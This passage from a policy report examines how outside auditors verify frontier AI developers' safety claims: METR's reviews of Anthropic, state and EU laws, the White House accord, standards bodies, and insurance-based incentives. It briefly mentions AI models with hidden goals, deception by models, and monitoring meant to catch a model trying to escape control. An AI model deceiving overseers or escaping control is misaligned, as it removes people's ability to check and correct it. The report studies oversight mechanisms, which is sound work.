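METR's reviews avoid the most obvious form of circularity. In the five reviews of risk reports, METR asked whether the risk was actually low, so Anthropic could not pass by setting itself an easy rule. In the assessment of the four companies, METR also chose the threat to study. In November, it was willing to question whether Anthropic's models were still below an early warning threshold, which it could not have done if it had accepted the company's interpretation.

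METR also helps by reviewing both the original and the revised report, which keeps a record of what the company first claimed. But no reviewer can stop a company from changing its safety framework.

The reviews do much less to reduce Anthropic's control over the evidence and the choice of reviewer. Anthropic produced most of the private evidence on its own models, and in November it decided how much of that evidence the public could read. It chose METR and can choose another reviewer. METR's embedded staff get closer to the original records than METR could in October, when it had only the company's report, but they still need Anthropic's permission to be in the building.

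METR has criticized Anthropic's methods, its evidence and perhaps its reading of a threshold, and the company has allowed all of this to appear. But METR has never reached the most unwelcome conclusion, that the risk from one of Anthropic's models is unacceptably high, so nobody knows whether the company would respond by delaying a release, disputing the finding or looking for another evaluator.

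## What laws and government agreements give a verifier

METR's six evaluators work inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. A law could give a verifier access without the company's consent and penalize the company for ignoring the findings. So far, Illinois is the only American state to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and the requirement begins in 2028. The other laws mostly make companies publish documents, or regulate auditors that no company has to hire.

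| Instrument | Who writes the criteria | Who picks the auditor | Access for the auditor | What the public gets | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The company | No audit duty | None | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The company | No audit duty | None | Much the same as in California | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
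| EU Code of Practice | The company, for risks the code lists | The company, but the European Commission can appoint its own experts | Enough to test the model | Summaries, where needed | Fine of up to 3% of world turnover |
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Summary and redacted audit report | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state, but only for auditors | The company, if it wants an audit | None | Facts about the auditor, not its findings | The auditor may lose its status for misconduct |
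| White House accord | The companies | The company | None stated | Nothing stated | A board committee oversees repairs |

### Laws that rely on disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, set the pattern for later laws. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law also creates a system for reporting safety incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers, and sets a civil penalty that the attorney general can enforce (California Governor's Office, 2025).

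Outside verifiers have no guaranteed role in this. A framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties to assess risk, but a company could apparently say that it rarely uses them. A watchdog that suspects a breach has to work from public documents and hope that the attorney general acts, as in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

The law leaves verification to government bodies, and Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. They also say that one of the state's choices in implementing the law is how detailed frameworks must be. Officials could reduce companies' control over the criteria without new legislation by rejecting frameworks that lack measurable thresholds, although it's unclear whether the statute would support this.

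New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York adds an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services and higher fines for repeat violations. Neither state has an equivalent of the Illinois audit, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out.

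Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with these two laws because all of them generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific about outside checks. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The code lists risks that every signatory must assess, such as loss of control and help with biological weapons, but each company decides how much of each risk is acceptable. Signatories give their full frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary.

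The AI Act also lets the Commission run its own evaluation of a model, either to investigate a serious risk or to judge compliance when the company's documents aren't enough. It can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code. No American instrument in the table lets anyone but the company pick the evaluator. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines only since August 2026, so nobody knows how willing it is to use the power.

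### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must publish a framework and hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's main section. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal model use. But the act only requires the developer to describe its approach to each subject, so the developer still decides where a threshold lies and what happens when a model crosses it.

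The audit is slightly broader than an ordinary compliance review because the same section of the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could therefore ask whether a company misled the public when it announced that a model had not crossed a threshold. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. In November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, while Anthropic had judged that they had not. An Illinois auditor could agree with METR and still find that Anthropic had complied, as long as Anthropic's judgment was reasonable and made in good faith.

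Under the Illinois rules, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. A lab could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the next year. Illinois also sets no limit on how many years a firm may audit the same developer. Even the ordinary system in Gujarat, under which auditors routinely reported false readings, had a three-year limit.

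The act's biggest improvement on the voluntary reviews is access. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. By contrast, METR's October review of misalignment at Anthropic used only the internal version of one report. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can forbid notes and copies, which protects secrets but would slow a large review.

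The act does not specify who decides what is "reasonably necessary" when the auditor and the company disagree. It also gives access to "materials", a word that clearly covers logs and minutes but may not cover interviews with staff or new tests of a model. If a company withheld so much that a proper audit was impossible, the attorney general could argue that it had violated the act by failing to have the required audit, but a company that withheld one important file would be much harder to pursue.

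The act also doesn't protect employees who report only to the auditor. When staff responsible for handling safety incidents report a violation or a serious danger, the act protects them only if they tell the state, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. An employee who showed the auditor evidence of a breach before telling anyone else would have to rely on some other law or on the company's goodwill. After the dismissals at OpenAI, this seems a serious omission. The legislature could fix it by adding the auditor to the list.

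The auditor's report has to describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with any material deviations and the reasons for them
- the company's internal controls, in detail
- how the auditor did the work and what kinds of information it reviewed
- who took part, and any conflicts of interest

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer can redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe each type of redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow.

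Even the state may not see the full report. The attorney general can ask for access to it, but the act lets the company make the same redactions in that copy. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to have one sometimes. The company must keep the full version while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, so a court could probably obtain it in a lawsuit. But an attorney general deciding whether to sue would have to start from the company's redacted version.

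The Illinois act requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which may be the phrase that could help auditors most. Nobody has yet written such standards for frontier AI. The obvious place to borrow from is accountants' attestation standards, which forbid judging a client by unsuitable criteria. If Illinois auditors adopted that rule, a lab with a vague framework might be unable to get an audit until it clarified the wording. The act doesn't settle whether auditors must adopt it.

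An auditor who finds a serious breach can describe it in a signed report, which the company has to send to the attorney general. The auditor can't delay a release or suspend a model. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under the act. A company that fails to comply with its own framework violates the act, so the report would be useful evidence. Private citizens can't sue under the act, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

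### How large the fines are

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, which takes in just over $500 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of more than $400 billion for 2025, so it takes in $1 million about every 80 seconds. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would be about $12 billion for Alphabet.

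When a company doesn't publish regular accounts, the fine can be compared with its valuation. A $1 million fine is less than a millionth of the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation at which OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Illinois can fine a company that skips its audit up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with some access to logs and decision records costs $1 million or more, so a company that considered only money might gain nothing by commissioning a thorough audit in the first year.

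The total also depends on how courts count violations. Anthropic's classifiers were off for contractor traffic for about eleven months. Suppose a court decided that a similar gap breached a company's framework. If the court counted the gap as one first violation, the penalty would be at most $1 million. If it counted each of about 330 days separately, the maximum in Illinois would be about $988 million. Daily counting seems unlikely, because the Illinois act sets a daily penalty, of $1,000, only for failing to file or correct a disclosure statement.

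Small fines put little pressure on companies to write weaker rules, but they also give a company little reason to delay a valuable product when an auditor finds a problem.

### California's rules for auditors

Two California laws from 2026 deal with the auditors themselves. One of them, SB 813, became law even though the Institute for Law & AI wrote that it failed this session. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of the year's statutes, filed on September 9, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, announced the governor's signature.

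The institute was describing an earlier version that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by an accredited private body. That protection was removed before the bill was enacted. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a court can consider that a company had an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

The remaining provisions create a system for designating independent verification organizations. By January 1, 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for them and procedures for suspending or removing one, for example over a conflict of interest, a false statement in an audit report or poor cybersecurity. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers whether they have enough technical expertise and are free of control by the companies they assess. Verification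 organizations may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but not payment that depends on the result.

The agency must also hold working groups to help identify standards, and these must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies know a lot that is needed to write the standards, and engineers from rival firms may notice when a company proposes a standard that mainly suits itself. But the companies share an interest in standards that are cheap to meet, and the American accounting profession had a similar problem for decades. The law doesn't limit industry's share of the seats.

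SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a designated organization, so a lab that expected a bad result could choose not to commission an audit. Each organization reports to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on changes in its funding that bear on its independence, but not on what it found at particular companies.

The second law, AB 1405, which the governor signed together with SB 813, covers anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That seems to include reviewing whether a developer had followed its SB 53 framework. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the state to open a public register of such auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date forbids unregistered auditors to do this work. To register, an auditor mainly has to supply information, such as its certifications and standard procedures, so registration does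 not prove the quality of its work.

The conduct rules are stricter than Illinois's. Registered auditors can't take a job if any financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can't audit systems they helped design. A firm also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for what the firm is auditing.

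The legislature weakened one of these rules. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from working for a company until 12 months after they finished auditing it. The final version only bans them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could be lenient in the hope of an offer and accept it once the audit ends.

AB 1405 has better requirements for the audit report than the Illinois act does. The auditor has to describe what it did not assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access it received. A reader could then tell a clean finding based on full records from one based on whatever the company chose to share. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

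Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's detailed rules on independence and reports if they follow their own profession's standards, including the attestation standards. Under those standards, an accounting firm checking an SB 53 framework would first have to decide whether the framework's clauses were clear enough to audit. A specialist AI evaluator would have no such explicit duty, although it would probably understand the models better.

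### Connecticut, Virginia and Congress

Connecticut is trying to reward companies for getting audited. Its AI law, enacted in spring 2026, sets up a multiyear pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations. According to the Institute for Law & AI, certification by one of them would help a company defend itself in court but wouldn't fully protect it.

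The pilot gives companies a reason to hire a verifier, which California's new laws mostly don't. With at most five approved verifiers, a company would have fewer lenient ones to choose from. But companies would typically still choose and pay their verifier.

Virginia has so far only commissioned a study, which gives verifiers no powers. HB 797 directs a legislative commission on technology to recommend a law for licensing independent auditors under a new or existing agency. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised on the Illinois bill, describes Virginia's study as part of a foundation for outside audits.

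The federal FRONTIER Act is still a bill, but it would do more than any of the state laws to make verification compulsory. Members of both parties introduced it in the House in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organizations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which had separate sections on transparency, audits by verification organizations, and protection for AI whistleblowers.

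Reporting to a federal body would remove a weakness of the Illinois system, in which the company receives the report first and edits the state's copy. But developers would still typically choose which licensed organization to pay. The Illinois act lets the state accept compliance with a federal regime instead of its own if the federal rules are substantially equivalent and include independent audits.

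### The White House accord

The federal government does have an agreement with the companies, though not a binding one. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

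1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

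This is more ambitious than a compliance review in one respect, because an auditor asked whether controls work can criticize a useless control even if the company operated it as promised. The auditor can also report to the board committee instead of the managers who ran the controls. Congress set up a similar arrangement in 2002, when it put independent directors in charge of hiring financial auditors.

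But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to Basu, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". The text allows that governments might eventually turn its measures into law.

The original accord had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The White House set no deadline for the auditor to finish.

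Oddly, these deadlines require companies to hire an auditor a month before they need to have standards for the auditor to check. A good auditor could use that month to point out weaknesses in the drafts. But an auditor that helped write the standards would later be assessing its own work, which AB 1405 will forbid for audits under California law.

Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the December deadline with evaluators they already use, since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator". The deadline could make more difference at the other four companies. A company could also meet it by signing a contract for a narrow audit that ends in a private report, because none of the four layers gives the auditor a right to particular records or requires the company to publish the results.

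Avani Desai's related complaint, in *Schellman CEO* (2026), is that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assurance of this kind and would benefit if companies had to use accredited assessors, but the complaint is correct. The Illinois act and AB 1405 both define independence in some detail, so it can't be too hard to do, and the companies could adopt either definition now.

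Desai also wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start and to have someone independent review their work. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, and they could include these rules. The companies would then have written the rules for their own auditors as well as for themselves.

### What the companies still control

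Companies still write the criteria under all of these instruments. The EU constrains them most, because its code specifies which risks a framework must cover, though each company sets its own limits. California's working groups might produce standards that a designated verifier could use in place of a lab's own, but only for labs that hire a verifier.

Companies can also revise their criteria, but California and Illinois require them to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If such a law had covered the frameworks that xAI and Google DeepMind edited without explanation, those edits would have been open to legal challenge. The requirement would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because Anthropic published its reasons.

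The laws do weaken a company's control over how its framework is interpreted. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an Illinois auditor would have to decide whether OpenAI's reading of its own safeguards was right, and explain any deviation in the report. The state's attorney general could then argue for a different reading in court. California's attorney general can do the same under SB 53, but without an auditor's report to start from. The accord has no equivalent, so the company's board would have the final say in a disagreement with an auditor.

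Of the American instruments, the Illinois act also does the most to give verifiers evidence. If Google's framework under the act had included its commitment to re-evaluate an updated model, an auditor could have demanded the dated test records for the new Deep Think, though the public might still have seen only a redacted answer. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, nobody outside the government would have had a right to ask for those records, and the accord leaves access to be negotiated.

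Under every American instrument, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Illinois and California prohibit the worst conflicts of interest, and Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act would limit the company's choice to approved bodies. Only the European Commission can send in experts the company didn't choose.

Several of these gaps would be easy to narrow because one government has already written the clause that another lacks. Illinois could copy California's duty to report gaps in the evidence and the EU's practice of giving the regulator an unredacted framework. California could copy the Illinois audit. No government has yet adopted a requirement that an independent party decide whether a developer's framework is good enough before an auditor checks whether the developer followed it.

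## Other sources of leverage: standards, payment, publication and insurance

Most verifiers can't compel an AI company to do anything, and existing laws only partly make up for that. But a company will voluntarily accept a demanding audit if refusing would hurt it more than the likely findings would. Verifiers can therefore gain leverage from anything that makes refusal more damaging to the company.

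The incentive needed to get a lab to accept an audit depends on how much the lab expects to lose from one. Suppose an audit costs $1 million, and a serious finding would cost a lab $200 million in delays and lost business. A careful lab that sees a 5% chance of such a finding expects to lose $11 million by accepting the audit, while a careless lab that sees a 40% chance expects to lose $81 million. If a customer offers each lab a contract that would bring $50 million in profit but requires the audit, the careful lab will agree and the careless one will refuse. Weak incentives therefore mainly produce audits of the labs that need them least, although outsiders can learn something from a refusal if they hear about it.

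The customer also has to insist on a demanding audit, because the careless lab could otherwise buy a narrow one it was sure to pass. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her examples include measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

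### Standards from an outside body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA gets its authority from the SEC (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026).

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes a new body that the leading labs would fund. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would decide which models count as frontier, write the tests and run them. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. If the tests proved effective, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States.

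Under external standards, a lab would no longer write or revise the criteria it is audited against, so it could not lower a threshold by editing its own safety framework. It would also lose much of its control over how the criteria are interpreted.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a standards body by early 2027 without federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The labs originally wanted that oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, but nobody has announced how it would enforce the standards. OpenAI confirmed the collaboration on September 15, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI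 standards body*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), so at least one large developer may stay out.

The labs could dominate the body, in which case they would write the criteria together and decide who may audit them. Critics accuse FINRA of leniency even though the SEC supervises it. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", FINRA labelled none, while a consulting firm that advises securities litigators counted at least 13 that deserved the label. A former FINRA enforcement chief said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

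A joint standard would still have some advantages over separate ones. No lab could weaken it alone, and a lab that already met a high standard would have a reason to impose it on its rivals. But a rule that three competitors must agree on will probably be one they can all already meet.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends using only non-industry money to define "safe" and "tested". The labs could pay for shared testing tools instead. Compulsory fees on companies now fund American accounting standards, which suggests that a less strict rule could work. The most important condition seems to be that companies can't withhold the money when they dislike a standard. But the SEC could also threaten to write accounting standards itself, whereas the labs' planned authority has no government body above it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning,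 wants a clear road map from voluntary to mandatory participation, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

Evaluators have started to write standards too. METR, Transluce, AVERI and others founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, which has published its first standard, AEF-1. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, calls this an early "bronze standard". He wants a more detailed standard that would specify, for example, when companies should give auditors information about training. An evaluator could cite such a standard if a lab offered worse terms, though labs don't have to accept the standard.

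### Auditors the company doesn't choose

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and pay them from industry fees. A company would no longer control who audits it or who pays the auditor. Anthropic has accepted part of this idea. According to Fathom, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework calls for pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for evaluators.

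Audits should be easy to fund. A 0.01% levy on Alphabet's revenue of more than $400 billion would raise over $40 million a year, enough for about 40 audits at $1 million each.

Getting reluctant companies to join is the harder problem, because the clearinghouse's fee system would be optional and a lab that feared a strict auditor could stay out. According to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics, and a federal clearinghouse could face the same pressure. Assigning auditors at random would leave officials less room to interfere, but that requires several qualified auditors for each job. Apollo Research specialises in deception by AI models and SecureBio in biological risks, and few organisations could replace either.

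A nonprofit could run the fund instead. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* favors this, partly because competitors who pool their money can run into antitrust problems. To be eligible under the plan, assessors would need, among other things, a track record of testing AI systems by attacking them. This would keep out incompetent assessors but also new ones.

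Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They don't recommend any payment model yet, because there is little evidence about which works. The best available evidence is the experiment in Gujarat, which combined payment from a central fund with random assignment and surprise checks.

Even an auditor the lab didn't choose might soften its findings to keep its access, which labs currently grant one release at a time. A fixed term covering every release for, say, three years would reduce this pressure. The contract could list the grounds for dismissal, such as leaking secrets, and let someone outside the lab's management decide whether to dismiss the auditor.

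Auditors on long terms become friendly with the people they audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors go to Friday drinks with the staff and then find it difficult to criticise them (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). A single non-renewable term would limit these friendships and remove the incentive to please the company in the hope of a new contract. If a third of the team were replaced each year, the remaining members would still know the company's systems.

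### Rights to publish and to resign

A verifier with a right to publish can publicly report that a company refused to provide evidence. The company still controls the evidence, but it has more to lose by withholding it.

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he reserved Anthropic's right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that starts by reserving such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". This seems too strong, since no responsible company would let an evaluator publish a weakness that attackers could still use. But Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, has good reason to expect redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

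A contract could instead let the verifier disclose the existence and category of every redaction, and whether the conclusions depend on the missing material. METR negotiated something close to this with Anthropic. The contract could also let the verifier resign publicly, in wording both sides had agreed in advance. The verifier might state only when it left, whether it had received the evidence it needed, and whether a disagreement about the findings remained. The company would then find it hard to accuse the verifier of breaching confidentiality.

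A verifier that resigns loses its access to the lab, and other labs may become wary of hiring it. A verifier with four large clients can threaten to resign more credibly than one with a single client.

The best objection to both rights is that a company that fears publicity will hire an evaluator who doesn't ask for them. Brundage and colleagues note that companies and evaluators nearly always negotiate their contracts privately, so outsiders rarely know what an evaluator was free to say. If an accreditation body required the same publication clause in every contract, labs could no longer avoid publicity by choosing a less demanding evaluator. Publishing the terms of each contract would be an easy first step.

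### The same questions for several labs

Outsiders have no independent way to tell labs with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones, as an August opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues. A verifier can help by asking several companies the same questions, as METR partly did when it assessed four of them together.

Suppose a verifier asks five labs for the same eight kinds of record. Four labs provide all eight, and the fifth provides only five of them. Under separate contracts, the fifth lab could argue that nobody in the industry shares the other three kinds, but readers of a joint report would see that the other four labs did. Asking every lab the same questions also makes it harder for a lab to interpret a vague term in its own favour.

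Labs could respond by coordinating. If the comparison needed every lab's consent, the most reluctant lab would decide how detailed the comparison was. The verifier could avoid this by publishing the questions first and then reporting which labs answered.

A comparison can also mislead if some labs record their incidents more thoroughly than others. Elon Musk has proposed that leading American and Chinese labs test one another's models before release. Rival labs have the expertise and would be keen to find faults, but a company would have good reason to worry about what else its rivals might learn.

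### Customers, investors and public buyers

Brundage wants businesses to consider audits when they choose suppliers, and investors to examine safety before they invest. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. A buyer doesn't need legal power over the lab, because it can spend its money elsewhere. If the buyer specifies the audit criteria and the kind of auditor it will accept, the lab also loses some control over both.

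This market has started to develop. The American accountants' institute and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which works on AI insurance, have combined an established security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai advises buyers to find out which safeguards the assessor examined and what it excluded. Otherwise they may mistake a narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system.

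Buyers are a limited source of leverage because they mostly care about harm to themselves. A bank will want to know whether an agent might delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay for an audit of whether the same model could help a stranger build a biological weapon. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, similarly argues that market forces already encourage companies to take care over accidents involving their products, but give them too little incentive to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders.

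Buyers of frontier models also have few alternatives. A defence ministry that believes only two labs can meet its needs may waive the audit rather than lose a supplier. Investors have the most influence just before they invest, for example before a company's initial public offering. But they also want growth, and may not welcome an audit that could delay the next model.

### Competing verifiers or insurers

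Policy researchers disagree about whether licensed verifiers or insurers should check AI developers. Gillian Hadfield, who developed the idea of regulatory markets, would require developers to buy oversight from private regulators licensed by the government. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes optional certification, which would protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, where Ball was then a fellow, turned his proposal into model legislation.

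Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than a government agency would, and that competition keeps their standards current. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts a "race to the top" as verifiers compete. OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill for licensed verifiers. A lab that would refuse to be audited alone can sensibly support compulsory audits, because its competitors would have to undergo them too.

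The Institute for Law & AI objects that competition could instead favour the most lenient verifiers, because the labs would choose and pay them. This seems a particular problem for Ball's version. If every certificate gives the same legal protection, a lab has no reason to pay more for a strict one. The government would have to check verifiers' work regularly to find and remove the lenient ones.

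The institute would instead require labs to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer's own capital was at stake. Suppose a policy pays $1 billion if a disaster happens, and an inspection misses a problem that raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 3%. The insurer's expected loss rises from $10 million to $30 million a year. A verifier that missed the same problem would keep its fee and suffer only if someone later noticed the mistake.

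Insurers have improved safety before. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recounts how they funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which researched the fire hazards of electricity and certified products. An essay for the Institute for Law and AI explains why an insurer may invest more in safety than its customers would. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbouring houses, which benefits an insurer that covers the whole street but not the homeowner.

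Cyber insurance is a much less encouraging precedent, and perhaps a closer one. In 2012 American officials hoped that insurers would identify the best security practices and reward them with lower premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that insurers instead relied on questionnaires, which could show that a company encrypted its data but not that it had done so properly. Most set prices by revenue and industry, so better security didn't make a policy cheaper. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then took them by surprise. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, and want governments to require audits and incident reports now.

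This is strong evidence that a financial stake doesn't guarantee a careful inspection. But the cyber insurers also lacked good information. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify what customers said about their controls. AI insurers also can't tell whether the controls a company describes exist. Independent verifiers could supply this information, so the two proposals work quite well together if the insurer chooses the verifier.

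Insurance provides less leverage if certification removes the lab's liability, because the insurer then has less to lose. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that American developers are already generally liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm, and few precautions in frontier AI are well established. The largest labs may also have little need for insurance. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a forum post, argues that they can mostly bear their own losses and know the risks better than any insurer. A law would therefore probably have to create the liability and require labs to insure against it.

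Several participants have a financial interest in the answer. Trout works for AIUC, though it didn't fund his paper. AVERI's funders include both Fathom and AIUC.

### Losses too large or too rare to price

Insurance gives the weakest incentives where the possible harm is greatest. Suppose a lab has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage, an average of $500 million a year. Its policy pays at most $5 billion, so the insurer expects to pay $5 million a year. Safeguards that halved the risk would save society $250 million a year but save the insurer only $2.5 million. The insurer would not cut the premium by more than $2.5 million, even if the safeguards cost $100 million and were well worth it to society.

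Rarity makes this worse because insurers normally learn from past claims, and ten years without a claim would hardly distinguish a 0.1% yearly risk from a 1% one. The insurer would have to estimate the risk from how the models and safeguards work, which the labs and their critics already disagree about. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

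Trout accepts that an ordinary market wouldn't cover these risks well. He proposes a narrow legal duty to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A single insurer wouldn't have to underprice the risk to compete for customers. His plan would also forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, because the lab would be insuring itself with its own money.

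*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) adds that a mutual could enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. A mutual of frontier labs would have some of the same faults as an industry standards body, since the labs would own it. But each member would help pay for the others' disasters, so Google would have a reason to care whether OpenAI's monitoring works. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would create the same interest by making labs partly liable for one another's catastrophes, and notes that large American law firms already insure one another through mutuals.

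Other investors could take on some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn a high yield but lose their money if a predefined disaster happens. The bonds' price would roughly show outsiders how dangerous investors thought a lab was. Governments can cover larger losses than any private investor, and Trout (2024) proposes that they do so in return for a compulsory fee based on each developer's risk. He concedes that this fails for existential risks, because a government couldn't pay for those either.

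Insurance works best for disasters that are serious but small enough for an insurer to cover, such as a cyberattack that costs a few billion dollars. Insuring against these may still help with worse disasters. To price cyberattack coverage, an insurer would want to see a lab's incident logs and test its monitoring, both of which also help detect a model that is trying to escape control. The insurer would have much less reason to pay for research into whether a model has hidden goals.

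### Too few auditors for fast-changing models

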